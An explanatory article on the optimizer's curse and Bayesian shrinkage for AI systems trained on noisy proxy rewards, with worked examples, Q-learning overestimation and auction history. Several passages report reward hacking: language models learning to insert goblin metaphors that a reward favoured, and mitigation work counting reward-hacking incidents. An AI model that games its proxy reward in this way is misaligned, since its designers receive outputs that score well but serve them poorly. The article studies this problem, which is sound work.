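# The optimizer's curse as a reason for pessimism about proxy rewards

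## Proxy rewards and three reasons for caution

The optimizer's curse is the tendency for an option to turn out worse than estimated when it is chosen because its uncertain estimate was the highest. A high estimate partly reflects high value and partly reflects a lucky error. The effect appears even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors for each option taken alone average out to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) described it in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision analysis, the field that ranks investments and policies by measures such as expected net present value.

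In reinforcement learning, an agent adjusts its behaviour to raise a number called a reward. The designer cares about the true reward, which is the actual value of an action given what the designer intends. Nobody can write that value down in full, so the agent works from a proxy reward, a written or learned score that stands in for the true reward and contains error. An agent that takes the action with the highest proxy reward is exposed to the optimizer's curse, like the analyst with a ranked list. An agent that corrects for the curse will mark down uncertain high scores, which can look to an observer like a dislike of uncertainty.

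### A score and its error

A case from 2026 shows how a proxy reward can differ from the true reward. OpenAI offered ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality and trained its models with a reward signal meant to encourage a playful, knowledgeable style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that the models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Staff compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words, and found that the Nerdy reward tended to favour the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The designers wanted playfulness, but their reward also included an accidental bonus for goblins, and the models were trained to maximise the two together. The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, where that reward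 did not apply.

Many proxy rewards for language models come from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to score outputs. In the usual procedure, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Under a standard statistical model, the first answer wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the first answer's unobserved reward minus the second's. If d is 1, that probability is about 73%. Training fits scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Since the choices are noisy, subjective and limited in number, the fitted scores contain error.

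In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that even a reward written by hand is only an observation about what its designer wanted. In their example, an engineer named Alice writes a reward for a robot that must reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on grass and dirt, and later the robot meets lava. A reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour in Alice's tests as one that ignores it, so the robot cannot conclude from her written reward that lava is harmless. They therefore have the robot infer a range of possible true rewards from the written one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise treats the true reward as a random variable, because the agent does not know it.

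This kind of inference needs a prior, which is what the agent believes about an action before it sees the score. The agent combines the prior with the score using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, to get its posterior belief. The expected value is the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, suppose four in five of a model's answers are worth 5 points to the designer and the rest are worth 8. The prior mean, the average value before any scoring, is 5.6. A grader then scores each answer. The score is right half the time, 3 points too high a quarter of the time, and 3 points too low a quarter of the time, so the errors average zero for every answer.

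Suppose an answer receives a score of 8. It may be a true 8 that the grader scored correctly, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or a 5 that the grader overrated, which has probability 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. The overrated 5 is twice as likely because 5s are so much more common than 8s. The posterior probabilities are therefore two-thirds for 5 and one-third for 8, which gives a mean of 6. An agent that only maximizes expected value should treat this 8 as a 6.

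### Risk, ambiguity and selection

An agent might pass over an uncertain high-scoring action for any of three reasons, and the same grader serves to separate them.

Risk aversion means preferring a less variable outcome when the probabilities are given. Suppose the agent accepts the posterior, two-thirds on 5 and one-third on 8, and may swap the answer for another that is worth 5.9 for certain. A risk-averse agent may make the swap even though the original answer is worth 6 on average. Some formal rules build this preference into the objective. One utility function in *Optimal Policy Learning for Multi-Action Treatment with Risk Preference using Stata* (2025) divides an action's average reward by its standard deviation. By that ratio, an action averaging 6 with a standard deviation of 1.4 scores about 4, while an action averaging 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 11. An agent that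 chooses the second action knowingly accepts a lower average in exchange for less variation.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones, even when the expected value is the same. The classic example comes from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Two urns each hold 100 balls, every one red or black. One urn holds 50 of each colour, and the subject has no information about the mix in the other. A bet on a colour pays 100 dollars if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but they prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour they are betting on.

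No single probability fits those choices. If p is the subject's probability of drawing red from the unknown urn, preferring the known urn for red implies that p is below one half, but preferring it for black implies that 1 − p is below one half, which would put p above one half. Someone who settled on p = 0.5 would value every bet at 50 dollars and have no reason to favour either urn. Ellsberg reports that the pattern barely changed when people first saw a sample of one red and one black ball from the unknown urn. Later laboratory experiments found the same preference in many people, and most of the language models in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) showed it more strongly than people typically do. In his abstract, Ellsberg describes such people as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than in their best estimates, without actually expecting the worst.

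The best-known formal account comes from the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. Their decision-maker has too little information to settle on one prior and so keeps a whole set of them, C. The worst-case rule, also called maxmin, values an action a at

V(a) = min { E[u(a) | P] : P in C },

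where u is the utility of what happens and E[u(a) | P] is its expected value under the prior P. The agent computes the expected utility of each action under every prior in the set, keeps the lowest figure for each action, and chooses the action whose lowest figure is highest. If C contains every share of red between 40% and 60%, and utility is simply money, then a bet on either colour from the unknown urn has a value of 40 dollars. The same bet on the known urn has a value of 50. That reproduces the choices Ellsberg described.

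Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. The assumption that captures ambiguity aversion is about hedging, and it says that if someone is indifferent between two bets, a mixture of the two must be at least as good as either. Tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on wins half the time, whatever the unknown urn contains. An ambiguity-averse person may strictly prefer the coin toss to naming a colour, whereas someone with a single prior of one half gains nothing from it.

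People disagree about whether this attitude is sensible. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, point out that the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility when C contains only one prior, and they think people have no good reason to use more than one. They think the urn choices come from a habit that works well when an opponent could rig the odds, but that people misapply to an urn nobody is rigging. They add that an ambiguity-averse agent can be swayed by sunk costs or avoid free information. The dispute matters for AI because a system designed to follow the worst-case rule can behave in the same ways.

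For an agent with a proxy reward, the reward function corresponds to the unknown urn. Alice's robot may hold one hypothesis on which lava is harmless and another on which it is disastrous. As long as the disastrous hypothesis is in the set, the worst-case rule uses it alone to value a route through the lava, however improbable it is. The value of the graded answer can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the agent knows only that the share of answers worth 8 is between 5% and 35%. If it applies Bayes' rule to each possible share, the posterior mean for the answer that scored 8 ranges from about 5.3 to 6.6. A worst-case agent values the answer at about 5.3 and would give it up for a guaranteed 5.5.

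Selection bias in the estimate is a reason for caution even for an agent with no aversion to uncertainty. A plain expected-value maximizer choosing between the answer that scored 8 and another whose value is certainly 6.5 takes the 6.5, because the answer that scored 8 is worth 6 on average. The grader's errors cancel over all answers, but not over the answers an agent picks for their high scores, because those are disproportionately ones the grader overrated. For example, the highest score this grader can give, 11, always goes to an answer worth 8, while the lowest, 2, always goes to an answer worth 5.

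The effect is large in current practice. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of test questions. When every round used the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on new questions.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

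Selection bias is one of several failures covered by Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimize the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four mechanisms. Regressional Goodhart, the mechanism behind the optimizer's curse, occurs because selecting on a proxy also selects for the proxy's error. In their simple model, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so an option with a very high proxy value probably has both a high goal value and a large positive noise term. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this mechanism the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure.

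Hu and Tang describe an extreme case in which every proposed rewrite does the same slight harm and the loop draws fresh test questions each round. Noise still makes some rewrites look better than the version they would replace. The loop accepts those and records a gain each time, while the version it keeps gets steadily worse.

The other three mechanisms involve more than noise:

- Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes into unfamiliar territory where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a robot trained on grass and dirt reaches lava.
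- Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy by a route that does not raise the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores and the pupils learn nothing more.
- Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with different goals exploits the fact that somebody is optimizing the proxy.

Real failures mix these types. The goblins look mostly causal, since putting a creature into a metaphor raised the score without improving the answer. The type of failure affects what a correction can achieve. Correcting an 8 to a 6 required a known prior and a known pattern of errors, and knowing both is enough for regressional Goodhart. In the other cases, optimization changes the pattern of errors, so a correction based on the old pattern can be badly wrong.

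Designers who discount uncertain rewards rarely say which of these problems they are trying to address. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers the weight of a reward when several value estimates disagree about an action or when annotators disagree about its merit. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking (behaviour that earns a high proxy reward but a poor true one). The method assumes that the gap between proxy and true reward can be larger where disagreement is greater, but makes no assumption about whether the proxy is too high or too low. An agent could use the method to correct a predictable overestimate, to act on an aversion to uncertainty, or to do some of each, and we could not tell how much of each from the size of the discount alone.

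In the graded-answer example, the score was 8, the posterior mean under the 20% prior was 6, and the worst-case agent's value was 5.3. Of that agent's total discount of 2.7 points, 2 points correct a predictable error, and any agent that wanted the best average result would subtract them. The remaining 0.7 comes from the worst-case rule. Real proxy rewards do not come with a known prior and a clear list of errors, so it is much harder to tell how much of an agent's discount corrects a predictable error and how much reflects a further attitude to uncertainty.

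## Calculating how far the chosen action is overestimated

Suppose the grader from the earlier example scores two answers that are both worth 5, and an agent keeps the one with the higher score. The grader is 3 points too high a quarter of the time and 3 points too low equally often. The winning score is 8 if the grader overrates at least one answer, which has probability 7/16. It is 2 only if the grader underrates both, which has probability 1/16. The rest of the time it is 5. The winning score therefore averages 6.125, although each answer's score averages 5 when taken alone.

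The general result is an inequality. If S1 to Sn are the scores of n actions, then

E[max(S1, …, Sn)] ≥ max(E[S1], …, E[Sn]).

The left side is the average of the highest score. The right side is the highest of the average scores, which equals the value of the best action if the scores are unbiased. The highest score is never lower than the best action's score, so its average can't be lower than the best action's average score. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) derive the same result in *Valuing Winners*, a study of how to choose among treatments after a randomized experiment. They use Jensen's inequality, a rule about averages of convex functions such as the maximum.

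The agent does not necessarily receive the value of the best action, because it may have chosen a worse one. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, covers this case with a chain of two inequalities:

winning score − chosen action's value ≥ winning score − best action's value ≥ best action's score − best action's value.

The disappointment is the chosen action's score minus its true value. It is at least the chosen action's score minus the best action's true value, because no action is worth more than the best one. That difference is at least the best action's score minus its true value, because no score is higher than the chosen action's. This last quantity averages zero, since the scores are unbiased, so the average disappointment is at least zero. It is exactly zero only if the best action always gets the highest score.

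### Growth with the number of candidates

Smith and Winkler calculated the effect for three alternatives whose true values were all zero. The estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averaged 0.85, and since the chosen alternative was worth zero, the expected disappointment was also 0.85. The expected disappointment is proportional to the standard deviation of the errors, so a grader whose errors had a standard deviation of 10 points would produce an expected disappointment of 8.5 points.

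The figure rises as the agent considers more candidates. With equal true values and unit noise, it is as follows:

| Number of candidates | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler's own figures stop at ten. The last two rows come from a standard formula that Ben-Haim derives for the largest of n independent draws:

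m(n) = ∫ x · n · F(x)^(n−1) · f(x) dx.

Here f(x) is the density of a single error at x, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. For the largest of the n errors to equal x, one error must equal x and the other n − 1 must be smaller. The formula weights each x by how likely that is.

m(n) grows slowly: going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 0.73, and with normal errors m(n) never exceeds the square root of 2 ln n. But the overestimate can already be large with 100 candidates, a number easily reached in best-of-N sampling, where a system draws N outputs and keeps the one its reward model scores highest. If all 100 were equally good and the errors were independent, the winner's score would be two and a half standard deviations too high on average.

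This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which Smith and Winkler expected to fail in practice because estimates often share inputs. Several plans for developing an oil field may all rest on the same guess about how much oil is there. A shared error moves every score by the same amount, so it cannot help one action beat another. If the grader always made the same mistake on both answers in the opening example, the winning score would average exactly 5. When every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, the expected disappointment for equally good actions is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half. Negative correlation makes it larger. A designer who assumes independent errors for a hundred candidates from one language model, scored by one reward model, will therefore probably overstate the selection bias.

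### When the actions differ in value

Equal true values are the worst case, since there is no better action to find and selection can only pick out errors. Smith and Winkler also tried three alternatives worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with unit noise. Their original paper gave an expected disappointment of 0.22 at Δ = 1. After a reader questioned the numbers, Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the paper, traced the fault to their simulation model and raised the figure to 0.54. The old table still circulates, and Ben-Haim's notes reproduce it. Some of the corrected values are:

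| Spacing Δ | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With the corrected figures, a spacing equal to the noise removes little more than a third of the disappointment, even though the agent picks the best action 73% of the time. The reduction was about three-quarters with the old figures.

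Designers seldom know the gaps between the true values of particular actions, but they may know roughly how much the values vary. Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with variance τ² around a prior mean, and the score adds independent normal noise with variance σ². The scores then have variance τ² + σ², and the highest of n scores is on average m(n) · √(τ² + σ²) above the prior mean.

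Only part of that distance is real. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, uses the standard result for normal distributions. On average, a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of a score's distance from the prior mean reflects true value, and the remaining σ²/(τ² + σ²) is error. Multiplying the error fraction by the average distance of the winning score gives

expected disappointment = m(n) · σ² / √(τ² + σ²).

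When τ is zero, all actions have the same true value, and the formula reduces to m(n) · σ. The disappointment becomes small when the actions' true values vary much more than the noise.

Take 100 candidates with a prior mean of zero and τ = 1:

| Noise σ | Average winning score | Average true value of winner | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
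| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

In the middle row, value and noise vary equally, so half of the winning score is error. The noise doubles from the middle row to the last. This raises the winning score by about 2 points but lowers the winner's true value by about 0.65, so someone who compared the two graders by their top scores would prefer the worse one.

In this model, searching more candidates still raises the average true value of the chosen action. With τ = σ = 1, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the winner's average true value from 1.77 to 2.29, and its average score at 1,000 is 4.58. Half of any increase in the average winning score is an increase in true value, however many candidates the agent adds. This result depends on the normal distributions, and errors with heavier tails can behave quite differently.

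### Overestimating the winner and picking the wrong one

An agent can be badly wrong about what its chosen action is worth and still have chosen the best action available. Berman and colleagues define three quantities that keep these problems apart. Their selective winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own true value, and its average is the expected disappointment. Their global winner's curse is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the best option. Regret is the value of the best option minus the value of the chosen one, or what the decision-maker lost by choosing wrongly. It follows that

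selective winner's curse − global winner's curse = regret.

In the three-action example at Δ = 1, the winning estimate averages 1.22, the best action is worth 1, and the chosen action is worth 0.68 on average. The expected disappointment is therefore 0.54, of which 0.32 is regret and 0.22 is the global winner's curse. Smith and Winkler printed this 0.22 figure and later withdrew it. Their old table appears to have compared the winning estimate with the best action's value instead of the chosen action's.

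With 100 candidates and τ = σ = 1, the best candidate is worth 2.51 on average and the chosen one 1.77, so the expected regret is about 0.73. The expected disappointment is larger, at 1.77, because it measures how much the agent overestimated its choice, not how much better it could have done.

Disappointment and regret do not always rise and fall together. For two actions with unit noise, disappointment is greatest, at 0.56, when the actions are equally good. Regret is then zero because neither choice is worse. A formula in *Valuing Winners* gives expected regret as the gap between the two true values multiplied by the chance of choosing the worse action. Expected regret peaks at about 0.24 when the gap is roughly as large as the noise, and falls again for wider gaps because the agent rarely chooses the worse action.

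Correcting the overestimate can make the choice itself worse. Sample splitting uses half of the data to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its value. The second estimate has no selection bias because it played no part in the selection, but the choice now rests on half as much data. If the true values of two actions differ by one unit, and the full data estimate each value with a standard error of one unit, splitting raises the chance of picking the worse action from 24% to 31%. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, choosing the highest raw average was best for minimizing regret, but other methods often forecast the winner's value more accurately.

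An agent using a proxy reward needs an accurate forecast of its chosen action's value whenever it compares that action with an option outside the ranking, such as asking a human or doing nothing. Overestimating every candidate by the same amount does not change which one ranks first, but it can make that candidate look better than a safe alternative when it is not.

### Repeated maximization in value learning

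Many reinforcement learning agents take a maximum over noisy estimates thousands of times while they learn. Q-learning, a method from 1989, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After the agent acts, receives a reward r and arrives in a new situation s′, the method moves that estimate towards the target

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. Because the maximum tends to pick overestimated values, the target is too high on average. The inflated estimate then enters the targets for the situations that lead to this one, and the error spreads backwards.

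Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias of a single update. If n actions are equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by γε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average. With five actions, that is two-thirds of γε. If every update adds an overestimate c, the total approaches c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), which is 20c when γ = 0.95.

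Such errors can stop an agent from learning at all. Thrun and Schwartz considered tasks in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that. Discounting makes neighbouring steps on a long path differ only slightly in value, so a small overestimate can make a step away from the goal look better than a step towards it. In their worst-case analysis of a 60-step path with five actions per step, learning fails unless ε is below about 0.0094. In a simulated robot task, one of the methods they tested often produced values more than 10 above the correct ones, although no correct value could exceed 1.

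*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gives a simpler demonstration using roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all with an average loss of 5.3 cents, or walk away with nothing. The discount factor was 0.95. After 100,000 rounds of updating the estimate for every action, standard Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. A different schedule of step sizes reduced that to about $9.60, still far too high for bets that lose money on average. Roulette is close to the worst case for the optimizer's curse because it has many actions of nearly equal value and very noisy payoffs. The agent received its true reward, in dollars, so none of the error came from a proxy. An agent that learns from a proxy reward can overestimate an action's value both because of the optimizer's curse and because the proxy differs from the true reward.

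Van Hasselt's remedy resembles sample splitting. Double Q-learning learns two sets of estimates from separate experience, then uses one set to pick the best next action and the other to value it. In the roulette game, its estimates came close to the true values much sooner than Q-learning's did. The method can underestimate instead, because the selected action may not be the best one, in which case its value is lower than the true maximum.

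These examples don't show how often the problem arises in larger systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) compared the value estimates of DQN, a neural network that had learned to play Atari video games from the screen, with the rewards its final policy earned. The estimates were too high, in some games by a very wide margin, even though the deterministic games and flexible network should have kept errors small. In two games with extreme overestimates, the agent's score dropped as the overestimation began. A version that separated choosing an action from estimating its value gave more accurate estimates and played several games much better.

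"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" proves that the bias does not require random noise or independent errors. Suppose m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates add up to zero but are not all zero. If the average squared error is C, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by at least √(C/(m − 1)). The errors can come from a network that fits poorly or from too little data.

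Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimation would be harmless if it raised every value equally, since the agent would still prefer the same actions. In practice it varies between situations. An agent that makes a single choice is only disappointed by an inflated estimate, but a learning agent uses that estimate to decide which situations to seek out, so the error also causes regret by leading it to choose worse actions.

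### Earlier versions of the idea

In 1971, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described a close relative of the optimizer's curse. Oil companies bidding for drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico were earning less than they had expected. Thaler (1988) explains why in *The Winner's Curse*. A tract is worth about the same to every company, but the companies' experts disagree about how much oil it holds. The company with the most optimistic expert tends to bid the most, so it tends to win and then find less oil than its expert predicted. Thaler distinguishes a severe form of the curse, in which the winner pays more than the tract is worth, from a milder one, in which the tract is merely worth less than the winner's estimate. The milder form corresponds to expected disappointment.

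In a common-value auction, many bidders estimate the value of one tract, whereas an optimizer compares its own estimates of many actions. The tract is worth the same whoever wins it, so τ = 0 in the formula above, and choosing the highest estimate selects only for error. An agent choosing among different actions usually gains some real value as well. A bidder must also anticipate rivals' bids, which an agent choosing alone need not do.

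Selection can overcome a bias in the opposite direction. Thaler describes an experiment in which business students bid on jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The students' guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01. A designer who knows that a reward model tends to underrate answers therefore cannot assume that it also underrates the answer it ranks first.

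The application to a single decision-maker also predates 2006. In 1974, Brown observed that a firm's estimates for the projects it adopts will look too optimistic, because the firm never carries out the projects with low estimates. Harrison and March studied the gap between outcomes and estimates in 1984, and Smith and Winkler took the term "postdecision surprise" from them.

People who notice the pattern tend to blame the forecasters. Rasmusen cites a 1987 survey in which 80% of financial officers at large American firms thought revenue forecasts in project proposals were too high. Many suspected deliberate exaggeration or inexperience. Rasmusen shows that a firm would see the same pattern even if its staff were honest and their errors averaged zero. A manager who knows this will reject some new projects whose estimated returns slightly exceed the return on current business. This will look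 overcautious to outsiders, even though the manager in the model is indifferent to risk.

Smith and Winkler named the effect and proposed a Bayesian correction for it. The statisticians Rogard, Gelman and Lu reached a similar result independently in 2007, for decision trees with many separate two-way choices. Gelman later said that the optimizer's decisions aren't necessarily bad, but a naive estimate of their value will be too high.

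## Correcting the estimates with a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and to work out what true value such a measurement implies on average. Smith and Winkler describe the method as "disciplined skepticism". For an agent with a proxy reward, it has four steps:

1. State a prior over the true values of the available actions.
2. State how noisy each score is, by giving the distribution of scores that an action of any given true value would receive.
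3. Combine the two with Bayes' rule to get each action's posterior mean.
4. Choose the action with the highest posterior mean.

The grader from the earlier examples, with four in five answers worth 5 and the rest worth 8, shows what this does to a whole range of scores. Repeating the calculation that turned an 8 into a 6 gives:

| Score | Share of answers | Posterior mean | Score minus posterior mean |
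|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 5 | −3 |
| 5 | 45% | 5.33 | −0.33 |
| 8 | 30% | 6 | 2 |
| 11 | 5% | 8 | 3 |

The last column is the selection-bias correction. It is negative for the two lower scores, so the agent raises them. The corrections average zero when weighted by how often each score occurs.

### The normal case

The correction has a simple formula in the earlier normal model, where true values have variance τ² and errors have variance σ². Write μ₀ for the prior mean, v for an action's true value and x for its score. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of v is proportional to the prior density multiplied by the density of the score:

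exp(−(v − μ₀)²/2τ²) · exp(−(x − v)²/2σ²).

The combined exponent is quadratic in v, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean is the v that makes the exponent largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(μ₀ − v)/τ² + (x − v)/σ² = 0,

and solving for v gives

posterior mean = μ₀ + b(x − μ₀), where b = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The factor b is the fraction of a score's distance from the prior mean that reflects true value, as in Rasmusen's model. The agent keeps only that fraction, a correction statisticians call shrinkage. The posterior variance is bσ².

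For example, two actions might come from a population with μ₀ = 0 and τ = 1. Action A is familiar, so its score has little noise. Action B is unfamiliar, and its score is much higher but also much noisier.

| Action | Score x | Noise σ | b | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (familiar) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| B (unfamiliar) | 3 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.89 |

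The correction takes 0.3 off A's score and 2.4 off B's, which puts B behind A. The cut to B is large because noise can easily produce a score of 3. If B were worth exactly 0, it would score 3 or more about 7% of the time, but under the prior only about one action in 740 is really worth 3 or more.

The same formula raises any score below the prior mean. Suppose the only options are an unfamiliar action that scored −2, with σ = 2, and a familiar one that scored −1, with σ = 0.5. Their posterior means are −0.4 and −0.8, so the agent prefers the unfamiliar action despite its lower score and greater uncertainty. Shrinkage is therefore not always pessimistic, since a pessimistic rule would lower both scores. It resembles pessimism in an optimizer because an optimizer selects the highest scores, which are usually above the prior mean.

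### Why the expected disappointment is zero

Smith and Winkler proved that an agent following the four steps should expect no disappointment on average. The proof is short. Write x for the full list of scores, v_i for the true value of action i, and p_i = E[v_i | x] for its posterior mean. Let k be the action the agent chooses. The choice depends only on the scores, so once x is known, k is fixed, and the expected true value of the chosen action is its posterior mean:

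E[v_k | x] = p_k, and so E[p_k − v_k | x] = 0.

This holds for every possible list of scores. The law of iterated expectation states that an overall average equals the average of the conditional averages. Since every conditional average is zero,

E[p_k − v_k] = 0.

The argument does not require normal distributions, independent errors or a particular number of actions. It also does not require that k have the highest posterior mean. An agent that picked by raw score, or at random, would also receive on average the posterior mean of whatever it picked. The reason to choose the action with the highest posterior mean is that, given the scores, no other action has a higher expected true value.

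When the grader scores two answers, the higher score averages 6.9, but the true value of the answer that receives it averages only 5.9. The winner's posterior mean also averages 5.9, so using it in place of the score removes the entire overestimate of about one point. These averages all assume the agent's own prior and noise model. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that the correction is no longer guaranteed to work if the true values come from a distribution other than the prior.

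Unbiased scores can still need correcting because, as van Zwet and Cator (2020) explain in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, an estimate can be unbiased in two senses. It can be right on average for a given true value or right on average for a given score. Consider actions with B's noise and the same prior. Among actions that are truly worth 1, the scores average 1 and the posterior means average 0.2, so the raw score is unbiased and the posterior mean is too low. Among actions that scored 1, the true values average 0.2, so the posterior mean is correct and the raw score is 0.8 too high. An agent making a choice knows the scores but not the true values, so it needs the estimate that is right on average for a given score.

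Van Zwet and Cator argue that shrinkage reduces bias in selected results, although textbooks often present it as accepting some bias in return for less variance. They studied researchers who pay attention only to statistically significant findings, and showed that as the threshold for attention rises, the raw estimates exaggerate effects more, while the average error in the size of the shrunken estimates goes to zero.

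### The number of candidates

B's posterior mean depends on B's score, the noise in that score and the prior, but not on how many actions the agent compared. It is 0.6 whether B was the only action considered or the best of a thousand. Many people find this hard to accept, since the optimizer's curse grows with the number of actions compared.

Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, tested the claim with a simulation. He drew true values for ten drugs from a normal distribution with variance 1 and added noise with variance 4, the same as in B's score. In 500 runs he recorded one drug at random, and in another 500 he recorded the drug with the highest score. He then fitted a line predicting true value from score in each group. Both slopes should be b = 0.2 in theory, and the fitted slopes were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners. A winner with a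 score of 3 therefore had a true value no lower on average than a randomly chosen drug with the same score.

Senn explains that an agent with a fully specified prior already knows how the whole population of true values is distributed. It has in effect compared the action with an infinite number of others, so comparing it with a few more does not change the correction for a given score. A larger search does produce higher winning scores, and the agent subtracts more from them on average because the correction is proportional to the score's distance from the prior mean.

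*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) states the condition behind this result as a theorem. The posterior needs no adjustment for selection if each true value and its score are drawn together and selection then keeps some of these pairs. An agent would violate this condition if it rescored one answer until a score passed a threshold and then used only that score. Almost any answer passes eventually, so the passing score is much weaker evidence than a first score of the same size. The agent could fix this by using all the scores it had seen.

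A designer might instead calculate the expected disappointment and subtract it from the winning score. That correction does depend on the number of candidates, and it gives different answers for the same evidence. The table below applies both methods to a winning score of 3 when μ₀ = 0 and τ = σ = 1:

| Candidates | Expected disappointment | Score of 3 after subtraction | Score of 3 after shrinkage |
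|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.91 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.23 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.71 | 1.5 |

Both methods remove the whole overestimate on average over many searches of the same size, but subtraction is wrong for most individual winners. It takes the same amount off a score that barely wins and a very high one, even though the higher one probably contains more error. Subtracting the same amount from every candidate's score also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it cannot make an agent prefer A to B.

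Subtraction can still help someone without a credible prior. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) targets the average gap between a decision's performance on the data used to choose it and its performance in general. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) developed estimates and confidence intervals that remain valid given which option won. Such methods must account for the options that the winner beat, because without a prior the selection itself is the only evidence of the bias.

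The other candidates do matter to a Bayesian agent when they carry information about the prior. In Senn's second example, drugs come in chemical families whose members share an unknown average. The noise variance is 0.5, the best drug in a family scored 3, and the other members averaged 1. If the true values were independent, the best drug's posterior mean would be 2. If all members of a family had the same true value, it would be 1.6 with one other drug in the comparison, 1.27 with four others and 1.01 with 99.

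More candidates can also raise the best drug's posterior mean. If three-quarters of the variation in true values is within families, 99 other drugs averaging 1 raise it to about 2.2, because they are evidence that the family average is above the prior mean of zero. The extra candidates help the agent estimate that average rather than acting as a penalty for having searched.

An agent that corrects each score separately, ignoring correlations between actions, can be badly wrong. *Demystifying the bias from selective inference* (Lu and Deng, 2016) gives an example with ten actions, noise of σ = 2, and true values that share half of their variance. Shrinking a winning score of 3.25 on its own gives an estimate of 0.65, but the average true value of winners with that score is 0.40. When the errors are more strongly correlated than the true values, the agent underestimates the winner instead.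 Conditioning on all the scores removes the mistake in both cases. The true values of a hundred answers to one prompt are probably correlated, since an easy prompt tends to make all of them good, so a designer should not correct each answer's score in isolation.

### Where the prior comes from

The most direct way to estimate b is from a record of past scores and outcomes. A designer could take a sample of answers that a reward model has scored, ask careful evaluators what each is really worth, and fit a line predicting worth from score. Walters notes in the lecture slides *Empirical Bayes Methods* that in the normal case this line is the shrinkage formula, so its slope estimates b. If the true values are not normally distributed, the line is still the best straight-line prediction of worth.

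The designer has to fit a line that predicts worth from score. A line that predicts score from worth has a slope of 1 when the scores are unbiased, so it gives no correction. If true values are independent, records of past winners can be enough to fit the line, since Senn's winning drugs lay on the same line as his randomly chosen ones. This helps organisations that only learn how their chosen options turned out.

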